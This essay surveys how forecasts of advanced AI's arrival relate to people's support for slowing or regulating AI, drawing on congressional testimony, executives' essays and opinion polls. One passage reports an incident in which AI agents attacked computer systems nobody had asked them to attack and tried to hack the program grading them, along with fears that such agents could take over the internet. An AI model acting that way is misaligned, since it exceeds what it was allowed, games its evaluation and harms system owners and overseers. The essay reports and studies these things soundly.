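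In September 2026 Altman moved back towards restriction. He wanted slower development so that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up with capabilities, and he welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements and independent auditors, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). If a nearer date for AGI had been driving his policy views, those views should also have become more restrictive between 2023 and 2025. Other things changed over the same period, including the party in power, OpenAI's competitors and the evidence about how AI systems misbehave. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) also calls AGI a weakly defined term and loosely defines it as human-level work on increasingly complex problems in many fields, so part of the shift in his predicted dates may come from what he counts as AGI.

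Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains his change of mind in more detail. In July 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. He asked for compulsory testing and auditing of new models, not a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he argues that pausing made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't deceive anyone to a significant degree or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models do misbehave in informative ways, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

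This is a clear case of timing changing what a policy can achieve. In the decision model, a pause in 2023 had a low r even for someone who expected dangerous AI soon, and r rose as the models became worth studying. A 2023 survey would have recorded Amodei as having short timelines and opposing a pause. With much the same view of the long-run danger, he now wants development slowed, though he says that pacing doesn't mean halting.

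Amodei says two developments convinced him. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over the entire internet. We can't tell from his essay how far he would have moved if only one of these developments had happened.

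Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is the best example of someone whose policy views changed with his timeline. In July 2023 he testified alongside Amodei that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might take only a few years or decades. He gave the shorter timeline as a reason to act, and was especially worried by a date about five years away because society would need longer than that to prepare. That spring he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. But he had also become more worried that people could lose control of such systems, so his case doesn't show how much the timeline alone mattered. Stuart Russell, the third witness, asked for measures that would make sense on any timeline, including an off switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

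The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the sharpest recent change in timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He argues that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics in which AI has advanced rapidly, because it is easy to check whether a new training method works. He also cites a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. A follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), addresses technical doubts, such as whether researchers can measure general progress in AI.

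Patel's case for the new date is technical and doesn't depend on any view about regulation. When he introduced the Kokotajlo debate two weeks later, he wrote that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence requires a global treaty. Erdil, whose date is much later, also accepted that conditional view. So Patel's shorter timeline has not come with a clear move to a pause or to any of the other restrictive policies in the grid, though two weeks is a short time in which to look for one.

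### The call to slow down, and the reply about China

Amodei's September essay set off the largest public argument so far about slowing AI. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Garekar reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated support.

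Trump replied that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States must keep its lead over China. He also dismissed warnings of danger, saying they were about "things that won't happen", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Senator Ted Cruz had already opened the 2025 Commerce hearing with a reminder that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, The Boston Globe reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*. Slightly under half of Americans call competing with China highly important, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

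People also cite China as a reason to slow down. Christiano wants a pause until companies can protect their secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal superintelligence while it was being built, and American companies would then have to keep going even if their models were going wrong. Altman called for a compact between Washington and Beijing (Gonzalez, 2026, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

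The size of the American lead matters because a country acting alone can't gain more time than its lead without falling behind, however sharply it slows. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are eight months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead lasts 8 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 16 months. In that time the Americans make eight months' worth of progress, so they gain eight extra months for safety work. If they slow to a quarter of their speed instead, the lead lasts 8 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 10.7 months, and they make about 2.7 months' worth of progress, which again gains them eight months.

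The expected date of superintelligence doesn't affect this limit, but copying does. Chinese companies that relied on American advances would slow down too, while theft would shorten the lead. Amodei and Lifland both have short timelines and disagree mostly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so a treaty is probably necessary. Lifland also quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first.

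Amodei has since become more specific about the rules he wants. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five legislative principles in Amodei's second essay, which cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the chance depends on what companies and governments choose to do. This belief separates him from Lifland as much as his beliefs about timelines do.

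According to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), experts doubted that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would agree to a slowdown when they met later in September. Someone who shares that doubt can support a slowdown in principle but oppose every current proposal. People can also use a short timeline to argue for or against a slowdown, as in the RAND exercise described earlier.

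In this exchange, none of the politicians tied their position to a timeline forecast. Trump wanted no slowdown, and Vice President JD Vance wanted regulation done "smartly" but distrusted companies that begged for it. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted decisive action to slow development and cited the chief executives in support. What politicians do also depends on the particular danger. In June 2026 the White House, which prefers light regulation, banned two advanced Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it used export control law because no law specific to AI safety existed.

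### How much testimony can show

Committees choose their witnesses, and that choice largely determines which combinations of timeline and policy views appear in testimony. All four witnesses at the 2025 Commerce hearing, *Winning the AI Race*, were executives of companies that make or sell AI, chips or computing power (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). They all asked for policies that would speed up AI projects. The two 2023 hearings included researchers, and Russell, Bengio and Marcus all asked for strict rules.

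The framing of the questions also affects how to interpret the answers. Cantwell asked about standards as a way for American companies to move faster, comparing them with standards for electricity. A witness could have said yes with either safety or sales in mind, so coding that answer as support for regulation could misrepresent the witness's view.

Interests are harder to assess, because critics read the same interest in opposite ways. The media scholar Dave Karpf, who favours regulation but doesn't think the industry should write its own rules, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, saw the proposal as an attempt to lock in an early lead by burdening newer rivals with rules, and to avoid liability for a damaging cyberattack.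 Trump called it a hoax, saying strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Sacks's and Trump's accounts can't easily both be right, because the same policy would have to protect the leading companies and ruin them.

Interests can distort forecasts as well as policies. A company seeking investment gains from saying that powerful AI is near, and a company fighting a costly rule gains from saying that the danger is remote. A witness may pick the date that makes the policy look sensible. If many do, hearings will show a stronger link between timelines and policy than the witnesses' private beliefs would. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals requires one, though a company that wants a reputation for safety can bear it. Sacks made a similar point when he told companies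 frightened by their unreleased models to slow down on their own. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin.

Nobody seems to have published a study that codes testimony at AI hearings for both witnesses' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and the policies they propose. Such a study would include every witness from a fixed list of hearings and use separate teams to code the forecasts and the proposals, so that knowing one could not influence the coding of the other. It would also record how many witnesses gave no forecast, which may be most of them. It would need about 85 witnesses who stated both to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Comparing their testimony with forecasts they made before being invited would help show whether they changed their forecasts for the hearing.

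### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

A random survey avoids the selection of witnesses by committees. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials of American counties, towns and townships, one in spring 2022 and one in spring 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Both used the same questions and random samples drawn by the polling organisation CivicPulse. The first was completed by 524 officials and the second by 504.

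| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points, and the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. But the officials' expectations about specific effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, such as lost jobs, more surveillance and faster innovation, showed no statistically significant change on any question. Neither did their support for specific policies, such as a robot tax or a universal basic income.

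Hatz and colleagues asked officials about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, which is a crude substitute for asking when AI would reach a given level of capability. If ChatGPT had convinced officials that powerful AI was coming decades sooner, they should have expected more of its effects to arrive by 2050. They apparently didn't, yet they became much more supportive of regulation. The test isn't very sensitive, because each official saw only some of the questions. Roughly 300 answered each question about local effects in each wave, so a shift smaller than about 0.16 standard deviations would have been hard to detect.

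Officials' outlook to 2100 became more pessimistic between the two waves, by far more than sampling error could explain, so growing pessimism is a better candidate than shorter timelines for explaining the rise in support for regulation. However, the question about 2100 was also the outcome measure for an experiment within the survey, and the experimental material may have affected the answers. The two waves also surveyed different people, so it is impossible to tell whether the officials who became more pessimistic were the ones who came to support regulation, or whether both changes came from a year of news coverage in which supporting AI regulation became normal.

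Officials differed by party far more in their policy preferences than in their expectations about AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, estimated support was about 0.7 points lower among Republicans than Democrats for government regulation of AI, and about 1.7 points lower for a universal basic income. The parties' expectations differed significantly on only two of the questions about AI's effects, physical health and quality of life, by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Republicans were more pessimistic on both, which should have made them more supportive of regulation if expectations determined policy preferences. More than half of all the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and they may have found it easiest to rely on their general views of what government should do.

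## How much do trust and perceived danger explain?

In the 2023 AIMS survey, perceived danger, trust and demographics together account for nearly half of the variation in Americans' support for slowing or banning AI. No published study has included people's timelines in this comparison, so nobody knows how timelines would rank. In other surveys, perceived danger is a much better predictor of how strict people want rules to be than of whether they want any rules.

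### Measuring danger and trust

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses answers from the same 1,099 American adults who gave dates for AGI in 2023. Justin Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI and for banning advanced AI with the two three-statement scales described earlier. They also measured four possible predictors of that support, each by averaging the answers to several questions. The table gives each average on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reliability estimate based on how well the answers within each measure agree.

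| Measure | Questions | Average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction; robots or AIs may harm me, people in the USA, or future generations | 4.56 | 0.88 |
| Trust in government | Trust in governments as a part of AI systems; whether governments can enforce AI rules effectively; whether they have the power to regulate AI | 4.24 | 0.64 |
| Trust in AI companies | Trust in companies as a part of AI systems; whether developers put safety over profits; whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions | 3.34 | 0.76 |
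| Trust in AI technologies | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI | 3.91 | 0.90 |

None of the risk questions mentions a date. Only the statement about extinction clearly concerns very advanced AI, and it got the least agreement of the four (3.86, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations). Someone who worries that chatbots mislead children could score high on perceived risk while thinking AGI is a century away.

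The team's models do not include respondents' AI timelines. Besides the four measures, the only predictors are gender, age, income, education, race, political orientation and how often people encounter AI.

### What the regressions found

A regression estimates how support changes with one predictor when the others stay the same. The team's first model included demographics and exposure to AI, which explained 8% of the differences in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. The second model added the trust measures, and the third added perceived risk. Each coefficient below is the change in support, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

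| Predictor | Slowing AI: trust only | Slowing AI: trust and risk | Bans: trust only | Bans: trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | not included | +0.49 | not included | +0.59 |
| Differences explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

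Perceived risk has by far the largest coefficients. If two people have the same demographics and levels of trust, the model predicts that one who scores 1.6 points higher on perceived risk will score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI. The model explains 46% of the variation in support, which is a large share because part of that variation is measurement noise. The support scale has a reliability of 0.77, so only about 77% of its variation reflects real differences, and the model accounts for about three fifths of that.

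How much of the variation in support for slowing AI is attributed to perceived danger and how much to trust depends on which enters the regression first. Perceived danger has a correlation of 0.60 with support, so it explains 36% of the variation on its own, and all the other predictors together add only 10 points. But if trust and demographics are entered first, perceived danger adds only 18 points. Perceived danger and trust overlap, and the regression can't show how much of the overlap is due to each. On its own, perceived danger explains 41% of the variation in support for bans, and it adds 26 points when entered last.

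These results are strong, but they are not evidence that timelines matter less. Four questions measure perceived risk, while the AIMS survey has only one question about the date of AGI and does not define AGI. As in the earlier example of measurement noise, the more reliable measure will look like the better predictor even when the two matter equally.

### Why trust in government has two effects

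Trust in government has almost no raw correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05), but its coefficient is clearly positive once the model includes the other kinds of trust. People who trust governments on AI also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50), and people who trust the companies tend to be less supportive of slowing AI (−0.41). From these two correlations alone, we would expect a correlation of about −0.21 (0.50 × −0.41) between trust in government and support for slowing AI. The actual correlation is much closer to zero, so people who trust governments want more restriction than we would expect from their trust in companies.

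Two of the three questions in the government measure are about competence, since they ask whether governments are able to regulate AI. In the decision model, competence corresponds to the share of the loss that a policy would avert. When the team used only the question about trust, the coefficients fell to +0.08 for both slowing AI and bans. Much of the effect of "trust in government" therefore seems to reflect a belief that rules would work. Someone like Anna in the earlier example would score low on the government measure.

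Trust can also make AI seem less dangerous. People who said they trusted governments on AI perceived less risk (a correlation of −0.31), which lowers their support for restrictions. People who trust their government may therefore believe in its rules but see less need for them.

### A network of German opinions

Bayesian networks offer a different way to trace how beliefs hang together. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, applied one to a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany, which the federal government's press office commissioned in June 2023. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows join variables that depend directly on each other. Each point has a table giving the probability of every answer for each combination of answers at the points that lead to it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance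 of any complete set of answers:

P(all answers) = product over variables of P(answer | answers at the points with arrows into it)

An algorithm searched for the arrows that best fit the data without making the network needlessly complicated. The researchers repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see which arrows were stable. They also ruled out some arrows in advance, such as those from attitudes to AI to a person's age or political preference.

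About 90% of Germans wanted legal requirements for AI. This answer was most closely tied to a person's view of the EU's planned AI regulation. That view depended mainly on how much they feared that AI would become uncontrollable. The table gives the network's estimates.

| View of the EU regulation | Share of everyone | Share among those who strongly fear loss of control | Share among those who strongly reject that fear | Want legal requirements for AI |
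|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 31.8% | 47.8% | 16.5% | 93.4% |
| Appropriate | 48.9% | 35.3% | 54.6% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 11.4% | 8.8% | 19.6% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 7.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 87.6% |

These figures show how the network passes a belief along. To estimate support for legal requirements among people who strongly fear loss of control, multiply each percentage in their column by the matching percentage in the last column and add the results:

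0.478 × 0.934 + 0.353 × 0.922 + 0.088 × 0.729 + 0.082 × 0.876 = 0.91

The same calculation gives 0.88 for people who strongly reject the fear. Fear of losing control nearly triples the chance that someone finds the EU's rules too weak, but raises the chance that they want any legal requirements by only about 3 percentage points. The second figure had little room to rise, since even 73% of those who found the EU rules too strict wanted some legal requirements.

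Only about 23% of respondents had heard of the EU regulation, so most were judging rules they knew little about. Their answers may reflect their general feelings about AI and regulation more than their views of the rules.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that views of the EU regulation account for 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements, but this figure is not comparable to the AIMS results. When 90% of people say yes, the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.09. Based on the conditional probabilities, the variance between the four groups' rates of support is only 0.004, which is between 4% and 5% of that. The published percentage fits only if it is a share of the variance in the network's predicted probabilities, rather than in people's actual answers.

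The German network has no variable for timelines either. The closest variable is agreement that AI will produce content indistinguishable from human work, which concerns what AI will be able to do but not when. It accounts for 13.3% of the predicted variation in fear of losing control and none of the predicted variation in support for legal requirements.

### Whether to regulate, how strictly, and who should do it

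A much larger survey also found that perceived danger only weakly predicts support for regulation in general. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States whether AI requires regulation and whether it is an opportunity or a risk to society. The correlation between the two answers was 0.11, so perceived risk alone explained about 1% of the variation in support for regulation.

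After controlling for other characteristics, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point regulation scale than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The gaps between people with high and low education (0.66) and between people aged 65 or over and those under 35 (0.60) were similar. People who saw AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity were the least supportive of regulation, which a single correlation can't show.

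These results probably differ from the AIMS results partly because this survey measured each attitude with only one question. But the surveys also asked about different policies. Someone who is excited about AI can agree that it "requires regulation", perhaps because clear rules would make it easier to use, while few enthusiasts would agree to ban data centres. Perceived danger should matter most for policies that would sacrifice some of AI's benefits.

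Lundgren and Tallberg tested this more directly with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, and this preference was stronger among people who saw AI as a risk or expected it to affect them badly.

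People with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for putting governments in charge, and people with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker one. Neither kind of trust was clearly linked to whether people wanted regulation. This suggests that trust affects who people want to write the rules more than whether they want rules, but Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the analysis in advance, and it compares people who differ in many other ways.

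People who see AI as dangerous don't always want it restricted. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that people who feel threatened by a rival country may want the same weapons, and that some may use "high risk" to mean that a technology is important.

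### Distrust of companies and distrust of government

A Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026 found that 74% of Americans had not much trust or none in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. But distrust can't be the only reason for wanting rules, because 86% in the same poll supported independent safety standards. Even if all of the distrustful 74% were in favour, nearly half of the remaining 26% would have to be as well.

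The AIMS results are consistent with the idea that distrust of companies raises demand for rules, and they suggest that it does so partly by making AI seem more dangerous. Trust in companies predicted less support for a ban, but this effect disappeared after controlling for perceived risk. With the same control, about half of the effect of trust on support for slowing AI remained. People may want companies to go more slowly for reasons other than danger, such as a dislike of their power or profits.

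There is less evidence that distrust of government lowers demand for rules. In Pew's 2024 survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, after the change of administration, Democrats had become the more sceptical party, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Yet 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI that October, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If distrust strongly reduced demand for regulation, Democrats should have wanted it less than Republicans did.

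One explanation is that people distrust the government on AI for different reasons. Those who think officials are incompetent may not want to give them more power, while those who think officials are too close to the industry may want tougher laws. A survey question about confidence in the government puts both in the same group, so their opposite reactions can cancel out.

People can also want regulation without wanting politicians to run it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, as Labow reports, and 31% approved of how Trump was handling it. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. Surveys that measure only trust in government and companies therefore leave out the regulators many people would prefer.

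### Confidence that AI can be controlled

Few people seem confident that developers will stay in control of AI. In Germany, about 70% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that they feared it would become uncontrollable. In the AIMS survey, the average answer on whether creators can control all current and future versions of an AI was probably about 3.4, where 1 means no, 4 means not sure and 7 means yes. (The published table gives 4.84, the same figure as for a question about governments, but that would not fit the average for the whole company measure.)

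Concern about controlling AI differs from concern about how people will use it. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. People can already misuse AI, so someone who worries mainly about misuse has a reason to want rules today, whatever their timeline. Timelines should matter more to someone who worries about autonomous agents, since that danger grows with capability. Experts show a similar division, in that those who want AGI soon are more confident that people can always switch off a bad system.

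Lundgren and Tallberg asked about a related belief, how predictable AI's consequences are. People who found them unpredictable were very slightly less likely to say that AI requires regulation (a correlation of −0.07), but they more strongly preferred proposals that put safety before innovation. Doubts about control, like perceived danger in general, seem to affect what kind of rules people want more than whether they want rules.

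### How a timeline could work through danger

A researcher could test timelines by adding each person's expected date to the AIMS regressions. Even if the date had no effect once perceived danger was in the model, timelines could still matter, because a short timeline may raise support for restrictions by making AI seem more dangerous. Holding danger constant would then remove that effect.

Suppose shorter timelines have a correlation of 0.4 with perceived danger, and danger has a correlation of 0.6 with support for a pause. If timelines affect support only through danger, their correlation with support is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. With danger in the model, the coefficient for timelines is

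(0.24 − 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.4²) = 0

Yet shortening everyone's timeline by one standard deviation would raise support by 0.24 standard deviations. The table compares this case with two others in which timelines have no effect on support. In one, fear of AI leads people to expect it sooner. In the other, a general attitude to technology influences all three answers, with correlations of 0.5 with timelines, 0.8 with perceived danger and 0.75 with support.

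| | Timelines affect danger, which affects support | Danger affects both timelines and support | A general attitude affects all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of timelines with danger | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation of danger with support | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of timelines with support | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Coefficient for timelines, with danger in the model | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
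| True effect on support of shortening timelines by one standard deviation | +0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The same regression result can therefore hide a real effect of timelines or reflect no effect, and a positive coefficient can appear even when timelines have no effect. A Bayesian network can't distinguish the first two cases either, because both sets of arrows imply the same probabilities.

The German study shows how much the choice of variables can matter. In the full network, fear of losing control accounted for nearly all the predicted variation in views of the EU regulation, and age for less than 1%. Cremaschi and colleagues also fitted a separate network to people who saw AI at least partly as a risk. They left the question about fear of losing control out of that network, and age accounted for 85% of the predicted variation.

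Timelines could affect support for slowing AI by changing how dangerous people think it is, and existing evidence allows a rough guess at the size of this effect. Among AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, earlier timelines had a correlation of 0.25 with higher risk estimates. In AIMS, perceived danger had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI. If the first correlation held for the American public and both were entirely causal, earlier timelines would have a correlation of about 0.15 with support and explain about 2% of the variation in it. The true figure could be several times larger or close to zero, because the public is very different from AI safety leaders and its timelines vary far more.

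The experiments described earlier tested parts of this chain, but only for jobs. Menon and Zhang found that earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing work, which is evidence against the link from timelines to perceived danger. Nobody seems to have tested the chain with a message about losing control of AI.

### One attitude behind several answers

Some of the strong AIMS correlation between perceived danger and support may come from a general liking or dislike of AI. In the German data, 64% of people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. A general attitude would explain why these answers go together, since an AI could be convenient and still escape control. However, people who know more about AI might also hold both views for separate reasons.

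Bullock and colleagues tested whether a single factor lay behind their measures and found one that accounted for 37% of the total variation. Following a common convention, they treated anything below 50% as reassuring, while noting that the test can't rule out bias from the survey method. But if all the measures shared this factor equally, it would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.37 between any two of them, more than half the observed correlation between perceived danger and support. The factor could also be a genuine belief that AI is dangerous, which would affect many answers for good reason, and the test can't distinguish that from bias.

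Surveys could help by also asking respondents about other technologies, such as nuclear power and gene editing. If those answers predicted people's perceived danger from AI, their AI timelines and their support for a ban, a general attitude to technology would be the more likely explanation. Interviewing the same people several times would also help, because researchers could see whether their timelines changed before or after their fear did.

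## How much do costs and values explain?

Two people can share a timeline, a level of fear and a view of the government, and still disagree about a rule because they differ in the costs they would accept. Cost is the least measured term in the decision model. Most polls on AI policy leave it out or describe it in a few words, such as "slower innovation", without a figure. Researchers have measured some values better, but they have asked much more about party than about concern for future generations.

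### Two ways to disagree about a cost

What a policy would take away is a question of fact, which better forecasts could settle. How much that loss matters is a question of values. If a testing rule would slow economic growth, its cost in the model is

C = growth lost × weight given to each unit of growth

Suppose Carla and Dev agree that the rule would prevent harm worth 5.

| | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|
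| Annual growth lost | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Weight on each 0.1 points | 8 | 1 |
| Cost (C) | 8 | 3 |
| Position | opposes | supports |
| Would switch if the loss of growth were | below about 0.06 points | above 0.5 points |

Dev expects three times as much damage to growth as Carla does but supports the rule. Even if they agreed on either forecast, Carla would still oppose the rule and Dev would still support it, so their dispute is about values. To identify such disputes, a survey has to ask people what they expect a policy to cost and whether they would accept it at a stated cost. Karger and colleagues came closest to this by collecting forecasts of each policy's effects and naming the tax that would pay for it. Economists rejected a job guarantee even though they expected it to raise employment, which is an example of a disagreement about what a policy is worth.

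### Questions that include an objection

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters from online panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute also campaigns on AI policy. Its release about a January survey in battleground districts, *New Polling* (2026), says that voters "want lawmakers to act". But the institute publishes its questions in full in *AI Toplines* (2026), so anyone can check which costs voters heard about.

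Eight of the questions each describe a proposal, give supporters' and critics' arguments, and ask whether the respondent supports or opposes it. One reads "Do you support or oppose formal safety review for advanced AI models?"

| Proposal | Critics' objection in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests required by law before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
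| Compulsory cybersecurity for powerful models | Costly compliance, slower development | 70% | 14% |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Costly legal disputes, leaks of company secrets | 69% | 14% |
| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, officials controlling which products reach the public | 65% | 19% |
| Limits on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | Less competitive US companies, rival industries abroad | 64% | 16% |
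| Permanent legal basis for the government's AI testing centre | Bureaucracy, too much government influence | 64% | 17% |
| Government tests for national security risks | Too much influence over companies, slower American AI | 59% | 23% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence, slower progress while China carries on without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

Support averages 65% for statements that include an objection. Between 82% and 86% of respondents agreed with three statements that don't: that powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch, that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. But these are broad principles, and the one about Congress describes the risk as serious before respondents say whether they agree. The gap of about 19 points therefore doesn't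 isolate the effect of mentioning costs.

A closer comparison suggests that stating objections has a small effect on support for government review. When the institute offered a choice between voluntary and required review, without stating objections to either, 65% chose required review. The same share supported a formal review after reading the objections to it. When a third question included a warning about red tape and slower innovation, 68% preferred a review like the one for new drugs to light-touch oversight.

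The AI Policy Institute says most of its policy questions were forced choices that paired each option against its strongest objection. Its three headline questions were exceptions. Each asked voters to choose between two of three options, which were no regulation, compulsory safeguards and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's. The descriptions of these options did not mention any loss of growth, medical progress or competitiveness. Voters preferred safeguards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and safeguards to a ban by 66% to 21%. When choosing between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban.

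Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed. Support also depends, then, on what people would give up by choosing a ban. Someone who thinks the alternative is no rules at all gives up little, while someone who could have both safeguards and new AI systems gives up much more. The pattern was similar for a ban on local data centres, which 57% preferred to unregulated data centres and 38% preferred to regulated ones.

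### Slower AI and the race with China

Other pollsters have included the cost in the question. The Axios Harris 100 poll, reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), asked whether companies should create AI slowly and get it right, or quickly and with mistakes. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which works on technological competition, asked whether to keep safety rules or develop AI as fast as possible (Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In an older poll, the campaign group America's New Majority Project asked about limits on AI before and after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

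| Poll | Stated cost of caution | Choose caution | Choose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris | Later breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Gallup | Slower development of AI capabilities | 80% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, review of models or AI opportunity | Less focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after raising China | China may lead the world in AI | 50% | 33% |

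Telling people that AI will develop more slowly doesn't seem to put many of them off. About as many people supported slow, heavily regulated development when the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked without mentioning a drawback. One reason may be that most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so they see slower development as a benefit.

Losing the lead to China looks more like a real cost. In the America's New Majority Project poll, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after respondents considered the Chinese threat. Because the same people answered twice, differences between samples can't explain the change, but they had just considered only one side of the argument. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the proposal with the least support and the most opposition was the only one whose critics warned that China would carry on without restrictions.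 Gallup found that support for American AI weapons depends on whether other nations develop them first.

Many people want both safety rules and an American lead in AI. In Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, so at least 59% must have given both answers. Some of them may expect the rules to reduce the lead only slightly, while others may expect a large reduction and accept it. Gallup's questions can't distinguish these groups.

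None of these polls gave a figure for the losses a policy might cause, such as a two-year delay in new medicines. Researchers could give randomly chosen groups different figures and see how fast support falls as the losses grow. If they also asked everyone how large a loss they actually expected, they could separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values.

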